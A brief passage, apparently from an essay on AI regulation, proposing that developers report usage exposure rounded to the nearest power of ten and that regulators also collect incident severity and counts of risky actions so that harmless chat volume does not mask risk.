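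Developers who object that such figures would reveal commercial secrets could report exposure to the nearest power of ten, which would be precise enough to compare with limits that differ by factors of 100. A regulator would also need the severity of each incident and the number of risky actions, since a total of mostly harmless chat would make almost any product look safe.
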